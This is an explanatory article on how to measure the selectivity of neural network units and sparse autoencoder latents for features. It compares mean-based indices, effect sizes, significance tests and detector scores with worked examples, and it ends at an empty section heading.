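# Measuring how selectively the units of a neural network respond to features

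## Units, features and what it means for a unit to be selective

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small computing elements, called units, and each unit produces a number for every input. Some of these numbers vary with recognisable features of the input. One unit of an image classifier may give high values for photographs of lamps and low values for most other photographs, and researchers describe such a unit as selective for lamps. A selectivity index is a formula for measuring how selective a unit is. There are many such formulas, and they do not agree. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several of them to the same image networks and got different results. They suspected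 that differences in measures, networks and tasks had led research groups to opposite conclusions about how selective units are.

### Units and the activation table

A *unit* is any part of a network that produces one number per input, called its *activation* or response. The simplest example is a neuron, which adds up weighted values from the layer below and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so many neurons have an activation of exactly zero on many inputs.

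In a convolutional network, each small filter slides across the image and produces a grid of values, called a feature map or channel. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) averaged each map over all its positions to get one number, and used "unit" for both single neurons and whole maps. In a language model, the text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and a neuron has a value at each token, so "an input" usually means one token together with the text before it.

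Neurons, attention heads and layers are not natural divisions of a network, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research that tries to explain networks by their internal workings. Researchers can measure a unit whether or not it means anything.

To measure it, a researcher picks a collection of inputs, the *input set*, runs each through the network and writes down every unit's activation. The result is a table with one row per input and one column per unit. A corner of one, with invented numbers, might look like this:

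| Input | Label | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | lamp | 7.1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Photograph 2 | lamp | 6.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Photograph 3 | shark | 0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Photograph 4 | bus | 0.2 | 0 | 1.9 |

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, starts from this matrix without the labels. Real tables are large. Gale and colleagues recorded how AlexNet, an early image classifier, responded to 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly, and two of the layers they studied have 4,096 units each.

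An index for a single unit summarizes one column of the table, usually using the labels, and a measure for a whole layer summarizes many columns. Both are computed entirely from the table. When two indices give different values for the same unit, it is because they discard different parts of its column.

### Features and the classes that stand in for them

People supply the label column, and the network may have learned to represent something else. A *feature* is a property of inputs that a network has learned to represent, whether or not anyone has named it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information and accept that some concepts in a network have no natural human description.

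Researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they call features: single neurons, directions in the space of activations, elements of a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit. Barez and colleagues likewise use the word for a structure inside the network whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. For measuring selectivity, it is easier to keep "feature" for the property and "unit" for the piece of network, so that the same word doesn't refer to both.

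A *class* is a label that people attached to the data, such as "lamp" or "bus". Classes are convenient because image collections come with them, but they may not match the features a network learns. A unit that responds to wheels will respond to buses, but also to cars, bicycles and prams, so its score for any one class will be mediocre even though it tracks its own feature perfectly. A unit that responds to open water will look like a ship unit in a collection where most photographs of water have a ship in them. Morcos and colleagues remarked that a class can be regarded as a very abstract feature, so their results might carry over to features, but stated that they had examined only class selectivity. Later writers have sometimes overlooked this restriction when quoting the class selectivity index from that paper.

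### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

Another obstacle to assigning each unit a feature is that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A unit that responds to one coherent feature is *monosemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and mentions one in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make it harder to interpret a network one neuron at a time. Neuroscientists have long studied a similar phenomenon, called mixed selectivity. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that neuroscientists tend to consider it a benefit, because cells with mixed responses give a population of neurons a richer and more flexible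 code.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network with more features to represent than neurons may give each feature its own combination of neurons, so that every neuron takes part in representing many features. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, and note that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues show why with an example of a model that has a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and must guess among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training that reduces this loss therefore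 favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get better units. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active elements, or *latents*, out of a large stock. Write **x** for the list of activations that one input produces in the layer. Latent *i* takes the value

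*fᵢ*(**x**) = ReLU(**w***ᵢ* · (**x** − **b**) + *cᵢ*),

where the weights **w***ᵢ* and the offsets **b** and *cᵢ* come from training, and the autoencoder then rebuilds the layer as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *fᵢ*(**x**) **d***ᵢ*,

with **d***ᵢ* a fixed direction belonging to latent *i*. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt version and adds a penalty on the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Another design simply keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero. From a layer of 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 latents in the run that they studied most closely, and found them much more often monosemantic than the neurons.

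A latent gives one number per input, so it gets a column in the activation table like any neuron, and every selectivity index applies to it. Unlike a neuron, though, a latent belongs to a learned approximation of the network, not to the network itself. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) therefore treats a latent as a candidate for analysis that may not stand for a concept, and Barez and colleagues warn that many latents may be illusory or have no causal role. Latents are also still hard to read in practice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) credits sparse autoencoders with teaching researchers a great deal, but describes their output as still complex.

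Latents do not come with labels, so Bricken and colleagues had to build proxies for the features they had in mind. This was easy for Arabic script, because its characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard. For DNA sequences, they scored how closely a string resembled a random run of the letters A, T, C and G. The latent detected DNA better than this proxy did, because it picked up sequences with spaces, punctuation or gaps that the proxy missed. The researchers saw no simple proxy for features such as text about fantasy games.

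### Three questions in one word

"This unit is selective for Arabic script" can be an answer to any of three questions.

1. How strongly, and how reliably, does the unit respond when the feature is present?
2. When the unit responds, how often is the feature present?
3. How does the response to this feature compare with the response to others?

The Arabic latent shows how much the answers can differ. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent, an enrichment of more than six hundredfold. By that measure the latent is highly selective, though the figure depends on what counts as responding. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activate it are Arabic, compared with 98% of those that activate it above 5. It also doesn't respond to all Arabic text. In five randomly chosen examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article,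 and a different latent was active in exactly those places. When the tokeniser had split a character into several tokens, the Arabic latent usually responded only to the last one.

The comparison with other features matters more for the network's neurons. Bricken and colleagues found that the neuron whose activity best matched the Arabic latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Such a neuron could look like an Arabic unit when Arabic is compared only with English prose, but not when it is compared with other non-English languages.

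Units that do well on one question mostly do well on the others. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each latent, they gathered fifteen texts that activated it, had another language model write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents whose activations were easy to predict from a short description, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not explain these failures, because human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

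Eighty-two in 1,347 is only 6%, but the share among all latents could well be higher, because Tian and colleagues had first dropped nearly four fifths of their sample. They dropped latents that were too rarely active or that stopped responding to their own examples once those had been shortened, and they concede that this may have favoured simpler latents. In any case, most people first look at a list of the inputs that activate a unit, and that list leaves out the inputs that should have activated it but did not.

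### From tuned neurons to grandmother cells

Selectivity has a longer history in neuroscience. The classic procedure, as He and colleagues describe it, is to map the inputs to which a single neuron responds. For distinct categories, the result is a list of those that raise or suppress the neuron's activity. For a graded property, such as the angle of a line, it is a *tuning curve*, which plots the neuron's response against the value of the property. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel prize for work of this kind on cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Morcos and colleagues based their class selectivity index on measures used in neuroscience.

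Some cells respond to edges, and others further up might respond to a whole object or to one person. These hypothetical cells are called "grandmother cells", a name that Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces to a joke. In a 1969 lecture at MIT, Jerome Lettvin told of a fictional neurosurgeon who removed every cell in a patient's brain that encoded his mother, then moved on to "grandmother cells". The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed a similar idea seriously, calling the cells gnostic units. Barwich complains that nobody ever settled what the term meant. It could refer to a cell for one's own grandmother or for grandmothers in general, and the cell might need the sight of her or respond just as well to her voice or the smell of her cooking. Researchers argued over the idea anyway. Roy (2013), who supports it in *An extension of the localist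 representation theory*, lists Horace Barlow and Jeffrey Bowers as fellow supporters, and David Plaut, James McClelland and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga as opponents.

Quian Quiroga's position is notable because he helped find the most famous candidate, a cell in a patient with epilepsy that responded to various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the cell did not respond to Aniston standing beside Brad Pitt, but did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, on her own, so its response did not always match whether Aniston was in the picture. The patient had also seen only about a hundred images. By an estimate quoted in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), between 50 and 150 others would have activated the cell.

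Later recordings have the same limits. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 neurons responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of these also responded to the written name. A neuron that responded to none of the pictures might have responded to one that was not shown. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a cell that responds to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, all three of whom acted in *Rocky* films. They interpret this as an association the patient learned from experience. A cell for "opponents of Rocky" would respond to these three actors in the same way.

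For artificial networks, Gale and colleagues follow Bowers in using a strict definition: a unit is *localist* for a class if every member of the class activates it more strongly than any non-member does. Bowers and others had reported such units, for particular letters and words, in recurrent networks that model short-term memory. The units appeared when the network had to recall several words in a row, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers proposed that overlapping patterns for several words at once would blend into an ambiguous mixture, which dedicated units avoid. Gale and colleagues then looked for localist units in image networks.

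### Two example units

Most units fall well short of the localist standard, so an index has to measure degrees of selectivity. Two made-up units show how much the choice of measure matters. The input set has 1,000 inputs in ten classes of 100, and one class is the target.

| | 100 target inputs | 900 other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 10 on ten inputs, 0 on the other ninety | 10 on nine inputs (one in each class), 0 on the other 891 |
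| Unit B | normally distributed around 6, standard deviation 0.5 | normally distributed around 4, standard deviation 0.5 |

Like many latents and ReLU neurons, Unit A is zero for nearly every input. Unit B has a steady background level and rises above it for the target.

Some common indices rank unit A as more selective than unit B, and others rank B higher. Unit A rarely responds to inputs outside the target class, and a target input is far more likely than any other to activate it. However, it stays at zero for 90 of the 100 target inputs, and nine of the inputs that do activate it are from outside the target class. Unit B's activation alone is nearly always enough to tell whether an input is from the target class, but the unit responds to every input in the set, and only 1.5 times as strongly to target inputs as to the rest.

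## Indices that compare average responses

A simple way to score a unit is to compare its average response to one class with its average response to everything else. For artificial networks, the best-known index of this kind is the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, which Gale and colleagues call class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS).

### The class selectivity index

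The calculation for one unit has five steps.

1. Record the unit's activation for every input in the set.
2. If the unit is a channel, average its feature map over all positions.
3. Average these numbers within each class.
4. Take the highest class mean, *μ*max, and the mean over all the other classes, *μ*rest.
5. Divide their difference by their sum:

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

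If activations cannot be negative, the score ranges from 0, when all class means are equal, to 1, when the unit responds to only one class. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that a unit that never responds scores 0 instead of causing a division by zero.

Unit A averages 1 over the target class and 0.1 over the other inputs, so its score is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. Unit B averages 6 and 4, so its score is 2/10, or 0.20. By this index, Unit A is far more selective, although a threshold of 5 on Unit B would classify about 98% of the inputs correctly.

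If a unit responds *r* times as strongly to its best class as to the rest, its score is (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1). A ratio of 1.5 gives 0.20, a ratio of 10 gives 0.82, and a ratio of 19 gives 0.90. As the score approaches 1, large differences in the ratio therefore change it only slightly.

Scores with the same name may not be comparable across papers. The mean over the other classes can be an average of class means or an average over all the remaining inputs, and the two can differ when classes differ in size. Gale and colleagues averaged over the inputs. A more serious discrepancy is that the printed algorithm for CCMAS in *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) sums the other class means, whereas Morcos and colleagues average them. With ten classes, that algorithm would give a score of −0.8 to a unit that responds equally to all of them and −0.71 to Unit B.

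### Relatives in neuroscience

To measure how strongly a cell in the visual cortex prefers lines at one angle, neuroscientists have long taken the difference between its responses at that angle and at right angles to it, and divided it by the sum of the two responses. In *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) point out that some papers instead divide the difference by the response at the preferred angle alone. A cell that responds twice as strongly at its preferred angle as at right angles to it scores 0.33 by the first formula and 0.5 by the second.

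An index by Moody and colleagues extends the latter formula to many conditions. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* applies this index to the units of a simulated network. The index simplifies to 1 − *μ*rest/*μ*max, which gives 0.90 for Unit A and 0.33 for Unit B. It always ranks units in the same order as the class selectivity index, since both depend only on the ratio of the two means.

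The *face selectivity index* (FSI) has the same form as the class selectivity index, but the researcher chooses the category beforehand:

FSI = (*R*face − *R*object) / (*R*face + *R*object),

where each *R* is a mean response. A score of one third means that the response to faces is twice the response to objects, and this is a common cutoff for calling a cell face-selective. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, carried the cutoff over to artificial networks. They showed each network 50 frontal faces and 50 other objects, kept the units that scored above one third, and compared those units with cells in the face areas of macaque brains.

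Fixing the category in advance avoids the upward bias that comes from selecting whichever category has the highest mean response. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no preference for any angle, added random noise to ten trials per direction, and obtained a score of 0.58, because the angle that happened to give the highest response counted as the preferred one. The class selectivity index is also biased upwards, because it uses the highest of many means.

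### What two averages leave out

The formula uses only the two means, so the spread of activations around them doesn't affect the score. A unit that gave exactly 1 for every target input and exactly 0.1 for every other input would separate the class perfectly and would score 0.82, the same as Unit A. Gale and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data for ten classes of 100 items. A unit that responded to a single item scored 1.0, and so did a unit that responded strongly to every member of one class and to nothing else. A third unit, which had a high background level and responded slightly more to one class than to all the others, scored only 0.06, even though all its highest activations came from that class.

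Real units behave similarly. In one layer of AlexNet, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues tested scored above 0.9. The highest score in any hidden layer was 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that most activated that unit belonged to the class in question. Another unit scored 0.93 with one such image in its top 100. Gale and colleagues attribute these mismatches to the many images that leave a unit's activation at zero. One of their units, which responded to many photographs of monarch butterflies, had an activation of zero for 596,734 images, more than four fifths of the total. These zeros lower the mean for the other classes, so a moderate mean for one class is enough for a high score.

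A unit that scores high for one class can score equally high for another. When Gale and colleagues repeated the calculation with each unit's second-best class, the average score in the same AlexNet layer fell only from 0.848 to 0.831. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

Simple arithmetic explains why this happens when there are many classes. Suppose that a unit responds equally strongly to *m* out of *k* classes and is silent for the rest. Its score is

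(*k* − *m*) / (*k* + *m* − 2).

With 1,000 classes, as in the image collection that Gale and colleagues used, a unit that responds to two of them scores 0.998, and one that responds to a hundred still scores 0.82. With ten classes, a unit that responds to two scores 0.80, and one that responds to five scores 0.38.

The unit that responds to five classes out of ten is useful because its activation shows which half of the classes an input belongs to, yet its score is low. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the class selectivity index, which is low for a unit with a little information about every class. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which takes into account information about several classes.

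### Scale, zero point and negative activations

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by the same positive number doesn't change its class selectivity index, because the number cancels. This is convenient in a ReLU network, where doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activations without changing the network's output.

A drawback of the score is that it does not reflect how strong the response is. A unit with a mean of 0.001 for one class and zero for the others scores 1, or very nearly 1. Some neuroscience researchers set a minimum. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action, correction* excludes a score when the total activity behind it is below 0.1 impulses, or when its 95% confidence interval is wider than 0.66.

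Adding a constant to every activation does change the score. The table shows what happens to Unit B.

| Subtracted from every activation | Target mean | Mean of the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | undefined |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

In every row the unit separates the target class from the rest equally well. The next layer could also offset the subtraction by adjusting its own constant terms, so the network would compute what it did before. Yet the score rises from 0.20 to its supposed maximum of 1, then goes outside its range, and finally becomes negative.

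The score stays in range for ReLU neurons and the latents of ordinary sparse autoencoders, because their activations are never negative. Neurons in most current language models can have negative activations. Many of these models use gated layers, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, at least one of which can be negative. If such a neuron averages 0.5 for the target class and −0.49 for the others, its score is 99. If the averages are −1 and −2, the score is −0.33, even though the average is higher for the target class.

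Researchers have tried several repairs:

- **Subtracting the minimum.** When Leavitt and Morcos worked with units that could go below zero, they first subtracted each unit's lowest activation. The score then depends on a single input. For Unit B the lowest of 1,000 activations would be around 2.4, which raises the score from 0.20 to about 0.38. With a million inputs the minimum would probably be lower, and the score would be about 0.29.
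- **Subtracting a baseline.** Raman and Hosoya measured responses relative to a blank image. If the mean for faces was then positive and the mean for objects negative, they set the index to 1, and in the opposite case to −1. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* has the same rule for macaque neurons. Language models have no obvious equivalent of a blank image.
- **Using absolute values.** *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* adds the absolute values of the two means in the denominator, which keeps the index between −1 and 1.
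- **Cutting off extreme values.** *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* shows any score above 1 as 1 and any score below −1 as −1.

The last three keep the score in range, but make it exactly 1 or −1 whenever the two means have opposite signs. A neuron with means of 2 and −0.01 then gets the same score as one with means of 2 and −2. For neurons whose responses can be negative, a measure that does not depend on where zero lies is safer.

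The class selectivity index is still a reasonable choice for comparing ReLU units across layers whose activations differ in size. It is also differentiable: a small change in the network's weights changes the score smoothly, so a training procedure can push it up or down. Leavitt and Morcos chose it mainly for this reason. They trained image classifiers to minimise

loss = classification error − *α* × (mean selectivity),

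where a positive *α* rewards selectivity and a negative *α* discourages it. They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with more units would not dominate. Because the index takes no account of spread, a network could earn the reward cheaply by silencing its units for nearly all inputs. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this, and found that most units still responded to at least 80% of inputs at settings where accuracy had already suffered.

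### Differences and effect sizes

The simplest alternative is the *mean activation difference*, which is one mean subtracted from the other. It is 0.9 for Unit A and 2 for Unit B, and adding a constant to all activations does not change it. Because it is in the unit's own activation scale, it is suitable for comparing several classes on one unit. It is a poor basis for comparing different units, because units with larger activations tend to have larger differences. Multiplying it by the weight of an outgoing connection gives the difference in the unit's average contribution to the next layer between the target class and the rest.

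Dividing the difference by a measure of spread solves this problem. The usual version in neuroscience is *d-prime*, which *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* computes for faces and objects as

*d*′ = (*μ*face − *μ*object) / √(½(*σ*²face + *σ*²object)),

where *σ*² is the variance of the responses in each group. For Unit B, both standard deviations are 0.5 and *d*′ is 2/0.5, or 4. Unit A's activations have a variance of 9 within the target class and 0.99 outside it, so its *d*′ is 0.9/√4.995, or about 0.40. The ranking of the two units is now the reverse of the ranking by the class selectivity index.

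*Cohen's d*, a standard effect size in statistics, is also a difference in means divided by a pooled standard deviation. It is identical to *d*′ if the two variances are weighted equally. The textbook version weights each variance by the size of its group, which matters when one class is compared with nine others. Unit B scores 4 with either weighting, but the textbook version gives unit A 0.67 because its variance is high in the small target group and low in the large remainder.

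Other researchers divide by the spread of the comparison group alone. To find cells that respond to particular pictures, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* takes a neuron's average spike count for one picture, subtracts the mean count for the other pictures, and divides by the standard deviation across those other pictures. This works with only a few presentations of each picture, but variation in the response to the chosen picture has no effect on the score.

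Effect sizes do not depend on the scale or zero point of the activations, so they are a better choice than the class selectivity index for neurons whose activations can be negative. *d*′ is differentiable, so it could also be used in training. It suits units like B, whose activations form two bell-shaped clusters, but is less suitable for units that are usually silent. For example, suppose a unit's activation is 10 for a tenth of the inputs in its target class and 0 for all other inputs. Every response correctly indicates the class, and the class selectivity index is 1, but *d*′ is only 0.47 because most target inputs produce the same activation as inputs from other classes.

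### Significance tests

Some researchers call a unit selective if a statistical test finds a difference between its responses to a category and its responses to other inputs. A *t-test* compares two means in relation to the uncertainty of their difference. A *rank-sum test* puts all the activations in order and checks whether those from one group tend to come higher. Since it uses only the order, very large activations cannot dominate it. A common form of the *t* statistic is closely related to *d*′. For two groups of *n* inputs each,

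*t* = *d*′ √(*n*/2).

For a fixed *d*′, *t* therefore grows with the number of inputs, and the p-value shrinks. The table shows the measures for the two example units. The *t*-test allows the two groups to have different variances, and *z* is the standardised result of the rank-sum test.

| Measure | Unit A | Unit B | All activations × 10 | Constant added | Ten times as many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
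| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | 0.20 | same | changes | same |
| Mean difference | 0.9 | 2 | × 10 | same | same |
| *d*′ | 0.40 | 4 | same | same | same |
| *t* | 3.0 | 38 | same | same | × 3.2 |
| Rank-sum *z* | 6.3 | 16 | same | same | × 3.2 |

The last column assumes that the new inputs have the same mix of activations as the old ones. In that case, Unit A's *t* rises from 3.0 to 9.4 and its p-value drops from about 0.004 to far below one in a billion, although the unit is no more selective than before. With large input sets, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. For example, with 1,000 target inputs and many more others, a difference of one eighth of a standard deviation produces a *t* of about 4, well beyond the common cutoff of p < 0.001. If the activations are bell-shaped, the best threshold on such a unit would classify only 52.5% of a balanced set correctly.

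The result also depends on the test. On the original 1,000 inputs, Unit A fails the p < 0.001 criterion with the *t*-test but passes with the rank-sum test, which gives a p-value below 10⁻⁹.

Statistical tests can check whether an apparent preference might be an accident of the inputs chosen, which is particularly useful when there are few inputs. Testing thousands of units requires correcting for the number of tests, since 4,096 units with no preference would yield about 205 false positives at p < 0.05. The *t* value can also be used to rank units if they all received the same inputs. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* uses the *t* value to measure each cell's selectivity for faces, and the face selectivity index to sort cells for display.

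Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four criteria for face selectivity on one image classifier trained to recognise both faces and objects. The criteria were a face selectivity index above 0.3, a *d*′ above 0.65, p < 0.001 in a rank-sum test, and p < 0.05 after correction in every *t*-test against another category. At single positions in the feature maps, the face selectivity index selected up to 20% of units, while each of the other criteria selected at most 3%. When Lado and Dobs combined the positions of each channel into one number, *d*′ selected the most, up to 35% of channels.

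These percentages depend as much on the cutoffs as on the formulas. Unit A would pass the face selectivity index cutoff of 0.3 but fail the *d*′ cutoff of 0.65, while Unit B would do the opposite. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* keeps cells whose peak *d*′ is at least 0.2, which Unit A would meet. Rankings don't depend on cutoffs, and Lado and Dobs found that *d*′ and the two tests ranked the channels similarly to each other but differently from the face selectivity index. This is consistent with the formulas, since *d*′ and *t* both divide by spread, unlike the face selectivity index.

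Lado and Dobs trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from the activations of 96 channels chosen by each criterion. Despite the disagreement between the criteria, the classifier's accuracy was much the same whichever one they used to choose the channels.

### The classes of the top images

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, proposed an index that sets aside the averages over whole classes and looks only at the images that activate a unit most. They take up to 100 of these images and weight each one by its activation as a fraction of the unit's maximum. The share of class *c* is then

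*f*c = (sum of the weights of images in class *c*) / (sum of all the weights).

Next they count the smallest number of classes, *M*, whose shares add up to a chosen threshold. With *N* images, the index is

*γ* = (*N* − *M*) / (*N* − 1).

The index is 1 if a single class is enough and 0 if every image comes from a different class and all the classes are needed.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and we count only images that produce at least 70% of the maximum activation. Unit A has 19 such images, ten from the target class and one from each of the other nine. Nine classes are needed to reach 0.9, so *γ* is 10/18, or 0.56. About 94 of Unit B's top 100 images belong to the target class, so that class reaches the threshold on its own and *γ* is 1. This index favours B because B's background response to other classes is rarely strong enough to enter the top 100.

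In their experiments on an image classifier called VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues set the threshold to 1, so every class among the top images counts, however small its share, and the weights have no effect. They found no class-selective units in the earliest layers, some in the third convolutional layer, and many in the fifth, where more than half of the units scored above 0.6. A score of 0.6 is far above chance, but it still means that the top 100 images come from about 40 different classes. If 100 images were drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes, they would typically include about 95 classes, for a score of about 0.05.

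The index is most useful for describing what a unit's top images share, because it also gives the list of *M* classes. A unit that responds to dogs' faces may get a low score if its top images are spread over dozens of breeds, but the list will show that they are all dogs. The score is of little use when there are few classes. With ten classes, *M* cannot exceed 10, so any unit with 100 top images scores at least 0.91.

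## Indices that treat a unit as a detector

A unit can serve as a yes-or-no test for a feature. The researcher picks a threshold, counts every activation above it as a "yes", and compares the answers with the labels. Statisticians have many scores for such tests, and most apply to units without modification. These scores depend only on whether each activation is above the threshold, so adding the same constant to every activation and to the threshold doesn't change them.

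### Scores at one threshold

A threshold sorts the inputs into four groups. Inputs with the feature are true positives (TP) if they activate the unit above the threshold and false negatives (FN) if they do not. Inputs without the feature are false positives (FP) if they activate the unit above the threshold and true negatives (TN) if they do not. At a threshold of 5, Unit A has 10 true positives, 90 false negatives, 9 false positives and 891 true negatives. For Unit B, the expected counts are about 97.7, 2.3, 20.5 and 879.5.

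| Score | Formula | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all inputs | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Informedness | recall + specificity − 1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |

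Unit B does better on every measure except specificity, although the class selectivity index ranks it lower. Accuracy is of little use here, because a unit that never responded would also score 0.90. If the feature were present in only one input out of a thousand, such a unit would be 99.9% accurate.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. It ranks units in the same order as IoU, since F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU).

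Informedness is 0 for a unit whose responses are unrelated to the feature and 1 for a perfect detector. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), which links sparse autoencoder latents to 11 concepts, uses the same quantity without naming it. It subtracts the probability that a latent fires when a prompt lacks the concept from the probability that it fires when the prompt has it, and keeps only latents with a positive difference. Gale and colleagues try every class and every threshold for a unit and report the highest informedness they find. This maximum is 0.09 for Unit A, at any threshold between 0 and 10, and 0.95 for Unit B, at a threshold of 5.

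*Recall at perfect precision* is a much stricter score. It is the share of inputs from the class that activate the unit more strongly than every input from outside the class, and it equals 1 exactly when the unit is localist. Unit A scores 0 because nine inputs from other classes tie with its best target inputs. For Unit B, the highest activation among the 900 inputs from other classes would typically be around 5.6, and about 79% of the target inputs exceed that. With 90,000 inputs from other classes, the highest would be nearer 6.2, and the score would drop to about 36%. A single odd or mislabelled photograph can also greatly lower the score. Gale and colleagues, who found no localist units in the hidden layers of AlexNet, therefore also report recall at 95% precision.

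### Scores over all thresholds

Other scores avoid choosing a threshold by combining results from all thresholds. The *ROC curve* plots recall against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold falls. The area under this curve, the *AUC* or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature activates the unit more than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no preference. The rank-sum test uses the same pairwise comparisons and in effect checks whether the AUC differs from 0.5.

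Unit A has only two possible activations. A target input activates it more than a non-target input does with probability 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099, and the two tie with probability 0.892. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.099 + 0.446, or about 0.55. Unit B's AUC is about 0.998.

*Average precision* (AP) summarises the curve of precision against recall instead. Starting from the highest activation, the researcher lowers the threshold one distinct value at a time and calculates

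AP = Σ (*Rᵢ* − *Rᵢ*₋₁) *Pᵢ*,

where *Pᵢ* and *Rᵢ* are the precision and recall at step *i*. Unit A reaches a recall of 0.10 at a precision of 0.53, and can reach the remaining 0.90 only by accepting every input, at a precision of 0.10. Its AP is 0.053 + 0.09, or 0.14. Unit B's is about 0.98. For a unit with no preference, AP is close to the base rate, which is 0.10 here, so an AP means little unless the base rate is known.

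The base rate also matters for a good detector. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within one group, so neither they nor the AUC change when the feature becomes rarer. Precision does, because the false positives come from a growing majority. For Unit B:

| Share of inputs with the feature | Recall at threshold 5 | AUC | Precision at threshold 5 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
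| 1% | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

In the last row, 24 out of 25 inputs above the threshold lack the feature. Raising the threshold to 6 would bring precision back to 0.94 but would miss half the inputs that have the feature. Base rates this low are normal in language models, and the base rate for Arabic script was about the same.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more common. The paper rejects the general rule, accepted by many machine learning researchers, that AP is the better score for rare classes. For example, a unit that detects insults might get a high AP mainly because it works well on the one web forum that contains most of the insults. AUC is the safer measure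 of selectivity for comparing input sets with different base rates, while AP gives a better idea of what a person would find among the inputs that the unit picks out.

### Precision among the top images

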